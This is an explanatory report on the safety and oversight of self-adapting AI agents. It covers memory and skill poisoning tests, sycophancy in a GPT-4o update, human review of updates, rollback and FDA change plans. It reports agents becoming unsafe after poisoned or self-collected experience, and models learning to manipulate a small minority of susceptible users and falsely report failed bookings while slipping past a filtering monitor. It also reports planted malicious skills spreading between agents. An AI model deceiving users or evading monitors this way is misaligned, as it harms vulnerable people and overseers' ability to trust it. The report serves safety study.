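| Route | Measure | Before adapting | After adapting | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9%, by telling the agent to treat memories as references, not rules |
| Model (Absolute-Zero, 7 billion parameters) | Safe replies to harmful requests | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75%, by adding safety training |
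| Tools (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals of malicious outside code | No comparison | 7.3% | 69.0%, by telling the agent to assess safety first |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1%, by adding a safety instruction to the selection step |

The warning about outside code helped most, though agents still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects. None of the other fixes restored the original level of safety. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues recommend scanning the code for flaws and having a second model check each reuse, but they did not test this.

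### Newer models and ordinary experience

With one exception, newer models have done no better on the memory test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) applied it to 11 of them in February 2026. In customer service, ten models gave unsafe replies in 90% to 100% of cases, compared with 0% to 10% without the memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe replies in any of the four fields. Each field had only ten cases, so a difference of 10 or 20 percentage points means little, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise from zero unsafe replies to nine or ten.

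Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted bad memories, but when given outside code, it accepted 86% of the malicious projects. A written warning reduced this to 3%, while the same warning only reduced Kimi-K2's rate from 88% to 87%. Warnings about memory also had uneven effects. One eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe replies in sales but left them at 100% in customer service, so developers can't assume that a warning that works in one setting will work in another.

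These tests still relied on memories that researchers had written. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect their own experience, only from harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated household. When the agents were then given harmful tasks, all seven models carried out more of them than before, on all three safety tests. On BrowserART, which tests agents that use a web browser, the increase ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (17% to 23%) to 14 points for two Qwen models. These increases are much smaller than those from hand-written memories, and are probably a better guide to ordinary use.

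Longer prompts can make models less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues checked whether length alone explained the result by replacing the experiences with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful browser tasks at the start, 51% with experiences, and 38% with the extra instructions. The content of the experiences therefore accounted for nearly all of the increase.

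In the cases where an agent switched from safe to unsafe behaviour, most of the experiences it had retrieved described how to get something done. An agent that has only completed harmless tasks has no examples of when to stop. Retrieving more experiences for each task made the problem worse. Adding examples of refusals reduced unsafe behaviour, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks.

Self-modification doesn't always make an agent less safe. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also describes a 48-hour experiment in which OpenClaw agents used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite their own character files. The researchers gave one agent's revised file to four models and tested each with 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. Every model was at least as resistant with the revised file as with the original. The attack success rate fell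 from 53% to 33% on Qwen3-32B, while two other models each resisted only one more attack. Safety was a popular topic on Moltbook at the time, so the agents had read a lot of advice about being careful. A forum that praised risk-taking might have made them less resistant.

### Fixes that change how the agent learns

Warnings leave the bad memory in place, so researchers have tried changing the memory itself. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mixed correct and misleading entries in an agent's memory, then ran three rounds of related questions. Its motivating example is a health assistant that stores a user's remark that caffeine relieves headaches, receives praise for repeating it, and eventually recommends dangerous amounts of coffee.

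In the last round, Qwen3-235B gave unsafe answers to 76.9% of the questions. Safety instructions reduced this to 45.4%, and adding a tool that let the agent correct its memories reduced it to 16.7%. On tasks where the agent followed stored procedures, the same combination reduced errors only from 83.1% to 70.0%. A model can often recognize a false claim about coffee from its own knowledge, but a procedure that omits a safety check looks like a success.

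Xie and colleagues also added simulated users who praised risky shortcuts and criticized safe answers that had drawbacks for them. This raised the share of questions that got unsafe answers in the last round from 76.9% to 83.1%. But the model had already answered 76.9% unsafely in the first round, so the misleading entries caused most of the harm, and what happened afterwards caused a smaller part.

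Another approach is to keep score of each memory. In the system presented by Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, each memory has a usefulness score $Q$ and a written note about its risks. After a task, a model estimates how much the memory contributed to the outcome, as a number $c$ between 0 and 1, and the system updates the score:

$$Q' = Q + 0.2\,c\,(r-Q),$$

where $r$ is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. A new memory starts at 0.5, and if it is fully responsible for a failure its score drops to 0.4, making the agent less likely to use it again.

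Cheng and colleagues measured trustworthiness as the share of test cases in which the agent behaved acceptably. On tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.758 to 0.581 with an existing memory system, even though the agent had learned only from harmless tasks. With TAME, the score fell from 0.762 to 0.728. On programming tasks, the score hardly changed with the existing system, so the decline depends on the kind of task.

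TAME has two weaknesses. On the tool tasks, GPT-5.2 performed slightly better without any memory. And $Q$ reflects only task success, so if the shop in the invented example counted a good rating as success, the score of a memory that recommends refunds would keep rising, and the written note would be the agent's only possible warning against it.

For changes to a model's weights, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, limit how much self-training can alter the parts that matter for refusals. They first identify the internal features that contribute most when a model refuses a harmful request, which make up less than 2% of the total. Each training step then follows

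$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(g_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, g_{\text{anchor}}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ for the size of the step, and $g_{\text{task}}$ for the direction that improves performance. The last term pushes back against changes to the chosen features, and $\lambda$ sets how hard it pushes.

Without the restriction, three small models that had refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests refused only about 70% to 75% after 500 steps. With it, refusals stayed above 95%, and the models improved at their tasks about as much as they did without it. This is much better than the result Shao and colleagues got by adding safety training afterwards. However, the paper gives $\lambda$ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and reports refusals of only about 90% at 0.5. Until someone reproduces the experiment, it is hard to know which setting produced the main result.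 A strong restriction also makes models refuse more harmless requests.

An agent can introduce flaws while trying to protect itself. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) found hidden vulnerabilities in security tools that an agent had built to defend against attacks.

### How harmless experience becomes unsafe

Many of these failures began with information that was true or useful where the agent first stored it. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that such information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it for longer, in more situations or with more authority than the original circumstances justified.

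Suppose a courier loses a parcel and a support agent refunds the customer. "This customer received a refund for a lost parcel" is an accurate record. If the agent summarizes it as "refunds resolve delivery complaints", its *scope* widens, because it now covers late parcels too. If the agent then turns the summary into a workflow step that issues refunds automatically, it gains *authority*, because it now triggers payments. If the step remains after the shop changes couriers, it has outlasted the conditions that made it sensible. The record, the summary and the workflow step would all pass a check for harmful content.

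Shao and colleagues observed a tool's scope widen in a similar way. An agent wrote a program to remove personal details from customer data, using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. It later used the same program for the same purpose on medical records, where age and postcode can also identify a patient. The program was no longer adequate, because it left both in place.

Chen and colleagues therefore separate permission to store something from permission to let it influence a decision. For instance, an assistant may need to keep an email that says "send the payment today" without treating it as an instruction to pay. Filtering out dangerous memories when the agent saves them can't enforce this distinction, because a memory may become dangerous only when the agent uses it for something new. Zhao and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their agents learned from harmless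 tasks and became less safe only when the next task was harmful.

### Learning from users' approval

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is a hard case because user feedback helped to shape the change, but people approved it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT supplied lines celebrating hunger when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations.

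OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Its first explanation of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback." A rating captures only a user's first reaction, so it misses cases where someone may like an answer that agrees with them but regret following it a month later.

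The update had gone through human review and OpenAI's staff had approved it, so by the definition used here ChatGPT had not adapted itself. OpenAI said that its tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Staff approved the new version as a whole, and nobody separately approved the lesson that agreeing with users is good. The users who tried it were also a poor check on that lesson, because they were likely to enjoy the same flattery that had earned high ratings in training. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

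Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that models can learn to manipulate only the people on whom it works. They repeatedly trained models on ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking assistance. The models learned to encourage harmful behaviour when a user would reward it, and to claim that a booking had gone through when it had failed. Such targeted manipulation is harder to notice than the flattery that reached everyone, which users complained about within days.

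In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. If a company checked 1,000 ordinary conversations with such a model, about 20 would involve susceptible users, so about 980 would look fine even if the model manipulated every susceptible user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also mostly missed the problem.

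Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into the training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. Both helped in some settings, but in others they led to subtler manipulation that the filtering model did not detect. Because the users were simulated, the experiments can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, but they do show that a model can learn to target a small minority of users without anyone intending it.

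Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond the conversations a model learned from. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* compared open models trained on the preferences of ordinary simulated users with models trained on the preferences of biased ones. In a separate test that put the models under pressure, those that had learned from biased users were more likely to contradict what they had earlier said they believed.

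### When a locked system falls behind

Locking a system stops it from learning to please its users, but also from learning anything useful. Suppose the shop in the refund example receives a batch of faulty kettles, and the share of customers who deserve a refund rises from 10% to 40%. A locked agent that still refunds 10% of cases will turn away at least three out of four people with a valid claim. An agent that learned from ratings might do better, since more refunds would now be the right response.

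This happened with Google Flu Trends, which used the frequency of certain Google searches to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes that figure with a delay. Google revised the model in 2009, after it missed the first wave of swine flu, then left it essentially unchanged until October 2013.

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) compared Google Flu Trends' estimates with the CDC's figures in *The Parable of Google Flu*. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the model overestimated flu in 100 out of 108 weeks. One likely reason is that Google's search engine had begun suggesting related searches and showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which probably led healthy people to search for flu-related terms more often. The flu model had stayed the same, although these searches were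 probably a weaker sign of flu than they had been in 2009.

Recalibration would have recovered much of the lost accuracy. The model's average error was 0.486 percentage points. Lazer and colleagues combined its estimates with the CDC's earlier figures and kept recalibrating the result, which cut the error by about half, to 0.232 points. Recalibration accounts for only part of that improvement, since a forecast based on the CDC's earlier figures alone had an error of 0.311 points. The searches were still useful, but only when combined with data that showed how far off the model had been.

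Decay of this kind is common, though its size and form vary. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard types of model on data from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, and found that quality declined over time in 91% of cases. They used historical data and did not measure products in use.

A model can also become less accurate in one respect but not in another. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built models that predicted kidney injury from one year of admissions to US veterans' hospitals, and tested them on the following nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. A hospital would have noticed little if it used the models to decide whom to check first, but if it treated everybody above a fixed risk, it would have treated more and more people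 unnecessarily.

Retraining can correct such errors, but the new data may again reflect the system's own effects. If doctors act on a warning and prevent a kidney injury, the patient's record shows the warning signs but no injury. A model retrained on enough of these records will no longer link the signs to injury and will stop giving the warning. Flu Trends avoided this problem because the CDC's figures came from doctors' reports and did not depend on Google's estimates.

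## Can people oversee a system that keeps changing?

People can oversee a changing system if its changes are few, readable and slow enough to check. Many self-adaptive tools change too often for that, and people who review an AI system's requests tend to miss dangerous ones. Human-adjustable tools are easier to oversee because a person decides on each change, but can still misjudge its effects.

To oversee a system that keeps changing, people have to know what changed, judge whether the change is acceptable, and be able to stop the system and undo the change.

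| Requirement | Human-adjustable tool | Self-adaptive tool |
|---|---|---|
| Know what changed | The person who made the change knows, but colleagues need a record | People depend on a log, and nobody can read a change to model weights directly |
| Judge the change | People can test it on old cases before applying it | The system may be using the change before anyone tests it |
| Stop the system | People can switch the tool off or decline to make the change | Interrupting a task doesn't remove what the system has already learned |
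| Undo the change | People can restore the old setting | Later updates may already build on the change |

A record of changes is useful even if nobody reviews each one, because it shows people where to look after a failure. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which corrupted memory shared by several agents looked like a fault in the model. An operator who mistakes one for the other may retrain the model and leave the corrupted memory in place.

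### What a test result covers

Suppose an agent refuses all 500 harmful requests in a test, then saves a new note that evening. The results now describe an earlier version of the agent, and how far they still apply depends on what the note can affect. When the home insurer in the earlier example raised its payment limit, only the last step changed, so old tests of how the system read and sorted claims remained valid. A note in an agent's general memory could influence any task, so it is hard to know which tests are safe to skip. The refund agent that Shao and colleagues studied behaved well for 60 rounds before it abruptly became unsafe.

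Provider updates cause the same problem. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. It notes in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of the tested feature a week earlier, which could change the results.

To find out what an update does, Chen and colleagues propose running a fixed set of test cases with and without it. A reviewer would check whether the agent now uses tools more freely, refuses less often, skips a confirmation it used to request or lets old information override new. Small changes can also add up, so they suggest comparing the current agent with the original:

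$$BD_t = d\big(b(A_0),\, b(A_t)\big),$$

where $b(A)$ is the list of decisions an agent makes on the test cases and $d$ measures how far two lists differ. They call the result *boundary drift*. If $d$ is simply the share of decisions that differ, an agent that now decides 6 of 200 cases differently has a drift of 3%. Those six changes could be new refusals of dangerous requests or new agreements to carry them out, so someone still has to read them.

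The scoring also has to stay fixed. Some experimental systems revise their own evaluator as they learn, so their scores may rise only because the test has become easier.

Even a good test can miss a harmful update that the agent has not yet had reason to use. In SkillMisevo-Bench, a test that Chen and colleagues describe, agents learned from a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks. Unsafe skills appeared in all 21 set-ups tested but led to harm in a fresh session in only 15, so a tester who looked only for harmful behaviour would have passed the other six.

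For robots, whose bodies also wear out, *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) recommends evaluating the whole course of changes, including how often safety gets worse. It also includes a penalty for changing faster than anyone can verify. Many software agents would incur that penalty, because they can save a note in seconds while a thorough set of tests may take hours.

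### Meaningful human control

Testing shows how a system behaves, but not whether anyone is in charge of it. The term *meaningful human control* comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners used it to demand that people remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for such control and argued that the idea also applies to civilian systems such as self-driving cars. They think having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has little control over the outcome.

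Their *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts relevant to those reasons. If the reasons or facts had been different, the system should have behaved differently. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but had learned to look for snow in the background, which nobody would endorse as a reason for calling an animal a wolf. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

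The reasons can come from the system's operator, its designers or lawmakers, and they don't have to be good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control of it, and is culpable because of that control. Meaningful human control is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a system to be acceptable.

The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects on the world. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail when two groups each meet only one of these requirements. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

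Self-adaptation doesn't have to break the tracking condition. The refund agent broke it by learning to pursue good ratings, much as the classifier learned to look for snow. But a locked agent can also stop responding to relevant reasons when circumstances change, as with the faulty kettles. Learning could then restore tracking. Whether adaptation helps or harms tracking depends largely on the feedback the system learns from.

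Tracing is harder to preserve. A provider might argue that responsibility for whatever a learning system does traces back to the decision to release it, just as a drunk driver's responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. This argument is convincing when the provider could foresee the possible results. An engineer whose thermostat can only choose temperatures between 10 and 25 degrees can understand every schedule it might learn, but no one can foresee every skill that an open-ended agent might write. Releasing such an agent may well be blameworthy, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm.

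A self-adaptive system fails the tracing condition when it changes in ways that no responsible person understands. A provider can prevent this by limiting what the system may change or making sure someone keeps up with the changes. Human-adjustable tools can fail the condition too. A user who copies a colleague's settings may accept responsibility for the tool without understanding what the settings do.

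Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators have a duty to check a system before relying on it, and that designers have a duty to make this check feasible. A pilot who has checked an aeroplane can assume its controls will work the same way throughout the flight, but the user of a self-adaptive agent may have to repeat the check after every update.

### How much work is it to review every update?

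Imagine a company whose agents make 1,200 updates a month, of which 1%, or 12, are harmful. Reviewers catch 70% of the harmful updates they see, and each review takes three minutes. (These numbers are invented.) If $N$ is the number of updates, $h$ the harmful share, $f$ the share that people review and $c$ the share of harmful updates they catch when they look, the number that get through is

$$M = N h\,(1 - f c).$$

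If reviewers check every update, the work takes 60 hours a month and 3.6 harmful updates still get through. If they check a random tenth, it takes six hours, but about 11.2 get through. Reviewers spend about seven hours for each harmful update they catch in both cases, so random sampling reduces the total work without making it more efficient.

A sample can also be falsely reassuring. Of the 120 updates the reviewers would look at, one or two would typically be harmful, and the reviewers would miss some of those. In about four months out of ten, they would find nothing wrong. A manager might then decide that the reviews were unnecessary, although a dozen harmful updates were arriving every month.

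Harmful updates also accumulate if nobody removes them. Even with full review, about 22 would be in the system after six months.

The insurer that adjusts its own workflow has much less to test. If its manager makes four changes a month, the company could spend a whole day testing each one and still use about half as much time as the full review. The manager would know when a test was due and could delay the change until the test was finished.

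### Do people notice dangerous requests?

The 70% catch rate in this example may be far too optimistic. People may start approving requests out of habit after seeing many similar ones, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid software testers who used Claude Code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, but the testers didn't know that.

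Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could plausibly explain the decline, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

These testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic published the results when it made an automated check the default instead of manual approval, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. Even so, the testers' catch rate was so low that real users would need a rate several times higher to reach 70%.

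If the company's reviewers caught only 13.6% of harmful updates, checking every update would still let 10.4 of the 12 harmful ones through. That is barely better than the 11.2 that get through when more careful reviewers check a tenth of the updates. At a 5% catch rate, full review would let 11.4 through, slightly worse than the partial review, and take ten times as long. These figures are only a rough guide, because a dangerous command may be easier or harder to recognize than a harmful memory. But a single reviewer with 1,200 updates a month would have to check more than 50 on an average working day.

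People pay more attention to some requests than to others. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to take individual actions, but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Most individual actions are probably safe, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless, and plans may need more correction. Still, a plan seems easier to judge than one command out of hundreds, because the user can see what the agent is trying to do.

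Users also adjust permission controls to avoid interruptions, and many use them to stop reviewing what the agent does. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of those who had written one had rules broad enough to allow almost any command.

### Watching and interrupting

People can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users move towards this approach as they gain experience. Newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of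 work between the agent starting and stopping.)

Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't necessarily given up oversight, and that being able to intervene matters more than approving every action. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the rise in interruptions among experienced users is weak evidence that people catch dangerous behaviour. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

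People seem to supervise agents less as the work gets harder. Among agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. Programming is easier to supervise than most work, because people can run the code and see whether it does what they wanted.

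Agents can reduce the need for constant attention by asking for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But an agent can only ask about problems it recognizes, so one that has learned something wrong may not ask.

These figures all concern how autonomously agents act. They don't measure how often people notice that an agent has changed its memory or skills. A user who interrupts an agent as it deletes files can save the rest, but if the agent has already saved a note to delete old files when space is low, it may delete more next week. To prevent that, the user also has to remove the note.

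### Losing the skill to supervise

Even an attentive supervisor needs to know enough about the system to judge it. Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why automation can undermine this knowledge. Her examples came from chemical plants, power stations and cockpits, where automatic controls handled normal operation and people were supposed to take over when something went wrong.

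A person who rarely controls a process gradually loses the skill to do so, but emergencies are often unusual and demand more skill than normal work. Bainbridge was also concerned that later supervisors of automated plants would never get the experience that the first ones had gained by running the plants manually.

Monitoring is difficult in itself. "Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) cites research from 1950 to argue that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

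Bainbridge saw a deeper problem when a company installs a computer because it decides better than people, then asks a person to check its decisions. The computer may weigh too many factors too quickly for the person to follow, so at best the person can judge whether the result looks acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get so little practice dealing with failures.

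Self-adaptation adds to this problem because knowledge of the tool itself also goes out of date. Plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone supervising a self-adaptive agent may need similar time to catch up whenever its behaviour changes. Bainbridge also warned that automatic controls can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. An agent could do this by learning to work around a failing payment service, so nobody notices the failure until the workaround also fails.

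More recent evidence supports part of her argument. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, cite a study of auditors with similar experience, in which those who had mainly worked with decision-support software were worse at audit tasks. In another study, financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to work without it. Such reports are weaker evidence than a test, because people can feel less capable without becoming so. In a third study, students wrote worse feedback for their classmates after researchers removed an AI assistant. This suggests that the students depended on the assistant, but the experiment did not measure long-term effects, so it does not suggest that they had lost a skill.

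Buijsman and colleagues point out that losing a skill isn't always a problem. A programmer who writes less code by hand may still produce better software with an assistant. The loss matters more when the programmer is also supposed to catch the assistant's mistakes. It is also hard to know when to look for mistakes, because AI tools often give no sign that they are failing. A radiologist who sees that a patient has moved during a scan knows the image will be unreliable, but an AI system may give a wrong answer with as much confidence as a right one.

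Adjusting a tool by hand gives people some practice and may keep them more alert, as it seemed to in the aircraft simulation. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process manually for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. A company could have its staff handle some refund cases without the agent. But a simulator can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so she argued that training for extreme situations should teach general ways of solving problems rather than set responses to particular faults.

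### Why undoing an update may not remove its effects

Suppose an assistant notes on Monday that a client has 60 days to pay invoices, when the contract allows 30. On Tuesday it uses that note to write a skill for sending reminders, and on Wednesday it uses the skill to plan the month's cash flow. If the user deletes the note on Thursday, the skill and the plan still contain the mistake.

The user could instead restore the assistant to its state on Monday morning. That would remove the note and everything the assistant built from it, but also everything useful it had learned since then. In the company with 1,200 updates a month, going back two weeks to remove one bad update would discard about 600 updates, nearly all harmless. Restoring the assistant also can't unsend an email it has already sent.

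Chen and colleagues call the later products of an update its descendants. Experiments confirm that these can outlast the original. In the SkillJack experiment, an agent turned corrupted records of past work into reusable skills. After the researchers deleted the source records, 80% of the attacks that worked through those skills still succeeded. Safety checks detected 98.5% of the corrupted records but only 11.4% of the skills made from them.

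The problem gets worse when agents copy malicious skills. In another experiment, EVOMAL, researchers planted eight malicious skills where coding agents could find and imitate them. Depending on the model, the agents wrote between 31 and 64 new malicious skills, all of which would remain if the original eight were removed.

A better repair starts by suspending the bad update, because deleting it first may destroy the evidence people need to trace what came from it. They then have to correct or remove each thing derived from the update and check that the mistake no longer affects the agent's behaviour. They can search only the stores they can access, so Chen and colleagues argue that any claim of recovery should list what people checked and what they couldn't reach.

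An agent that passes its tests right after a repair may learn the same mistake again if it still has the experiences that led to it. Chen and colleagues therefore propose letting the agent resume learning for a set number of updates and then repeating the tests.

Hardly anyone has tested this kind of repair. Chen and colleagues compared 12 groups of safety evaluations and found that ten didn't test rollback at all and two tested only part of it. None tested whether a user could challenge what the system had stored and get it corrected.

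One of the partial tests was of SafeEvolve, a method that edits unsafe skills and retires those that repeatedly cause trouble. It reduced the success rate of attacks in later sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%. But the agents' success rate on useful tasks in those sessions also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%, which suggests that SafeEvolve removed useful lessons along with harmful ones.

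## How do regulators approve a product that may change after approval?

Regulators have traditionally approved one tested version of a product and required a new application for any significant change. A self-adaptive product changes after approval, so US and EU law now allows some later changes without new approval if the company described them in advance. Aviation authorities are more cautious and have worked mainly on systems that stop learning before they go into service.

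Some software that looks for cancer in scans keeps learning after it is approved. If regulators approve it in January, the test results may no longer describe the version hospitals use in June. Requiring an application for every update would mean 365 applications a year for software that updates daily, but requiring none would let the company gradually replace the tested product with an untested one.

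### From locked algorithms to planned changes in the US

In April 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addressed this problem in its *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The framework distinguishes locked algorithms from adaptive ones and divides adaptation into two stages, learning and updating. During learning, the algorithm works out how to change, for instance from new cases. During updating, the new version goes into use. A person or a program can test the new version between the two stages.

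Until then, the FDA had typically authorized only locked algorithms. Its rules required a new application when a software change significantly affected a device's performance or created a new risk of serious harm, and the agency expected that retraining would often require one. The FDA concluded that this approach didn't suit adaptive AI and that it might need new legal powers to replace it.

Congress provided those powers in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the law on medical devices. A manufacturer can now make a significant change without a new application if the change is consistent with a plan that the FDA has already approved. The section covers devices of every kind, with or without AI. The FDA issued guidance on plans for AI devices on 4 December 2024 and a new version on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). (PCCP stands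 for *predetermined change control plan*, the official name for these plans.)

### What a plan contains

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes the scores a new version has to reach.
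- The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how the protocol reduces the risks.

The FDA's summary of the August 2025 version of the guidance describes the same three parts.

A plan can cover both self-adaptive and human-adjustable tools. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a consultancy's transcript of the December 2024 text, defines automatic changes, also known as continuous learning, as those the software makes itself, and manual changes as those that involve some human action, review or decision. One device can have both kinds of change.

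Automatic changes are harder to get approved. In the FDA's January 2025 webinar on the guidance, staff urged manufacturers to discuss such plans with the agency before applying, and to set guardrails that limit how far automatic updates can go. For an insulin pump that learns, a guardrail might be a maximum dose. *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (Paulsen, 2024) lists other points the FDA would probably consider for an adaptive algorithm, including how specific the planned changes can be, how the manufacturer will monitor performance at different hospitals, and how users will learn about a change the software made by itself.

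Each change in a plan must be specific enough to test and must keep the device within its intended use. A description such as "the model will improve with experience" is too vague to test.

### The FDA's example of a cancer-imaging system

The guidance describes a hypothetical imaging system that comes with a drug to make tissue easier to examine. Its software analyses images in real time and highlights areas that may be cancerous. Under an approved plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to make detection faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. Sensitivity is the share of real lesions that the software finds, and specificity is the share of harmless areas that it leaves unmarked.

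In the first scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model on data it collected under the protocol. The new version processes images 20% faster, and its accuracy is statistically equivalent to that of the original device. The manufacturer can release it without a new application but must document the change.

In the second scenario, the manufacturer wants to use the system with a different dose of the drug. The plan didn't cover this change, which could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so the manufacturer has to apply again.

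A plan covers a change only if it lists the change, the manufacturer has followed the protocol and the new version has passed the agreed tests. For example, if the plan sets a minimum sensitivity of 90% and a retrained model finds only 178 of 200 known lesions, or 89%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan, however fast it is. A significant change that departs from the plan would generally make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA could seize it or ask a court to stop its distribution.

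Manual and automatic updates could both use such a test, but a test becomes less reliable when a system takes it often. Imagine that an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the system proposes $k$ unsafe versions and each test is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{k},$$

which is 46% for 12 versions and 92% for 50. (The 5% is invented.) The risk grows if the manufacturer keeps using the same test cases, because the model may gradually adapt to them. The FDA therefore expects the protocol to explain how the manufacturer will keep test data separate from training data.

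Small losses could also add up. If each version only had to perform within one percentage point of the one before, ten updates could lower performance by ten points. The FDA guards against this by asking manufacturers to compare modified versions with the original device and to assess the combined effect of all the planned changes.

### Few devices have a plan

Patryk Dabek and colleagues identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had an approved predetermined change control plan (PCCP), as Eglovitch reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). The FDA approved the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023.

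Eglovitch's figures don't separate plans for automatic learning from plans for manual retraining. A manufacturer that retrains its model twice a year and has engineers check the result can also have a plan, but its device is not self-adaptive. So at most 43 of the 794 devices have approval to make significant automatic changes under a plan, and the true number may be much smaller.

Public information about what the plans allow is also incomplete. Dabek and colleagues found a list of changes for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. They found all four for 72%, so at least one was missing for about 12 of the 43. The FDA expects every plan it approves to include a list, a protocol and an impact assessment, so manufacturers probably submitted some of the missing items without disclosing them.

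### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers a much wider range of products. Its definition of AI includes both locked and self-adaptive systems. The strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or critical infrastructure, and those that serve as safety components of certain products. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it needs a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets these requirements.

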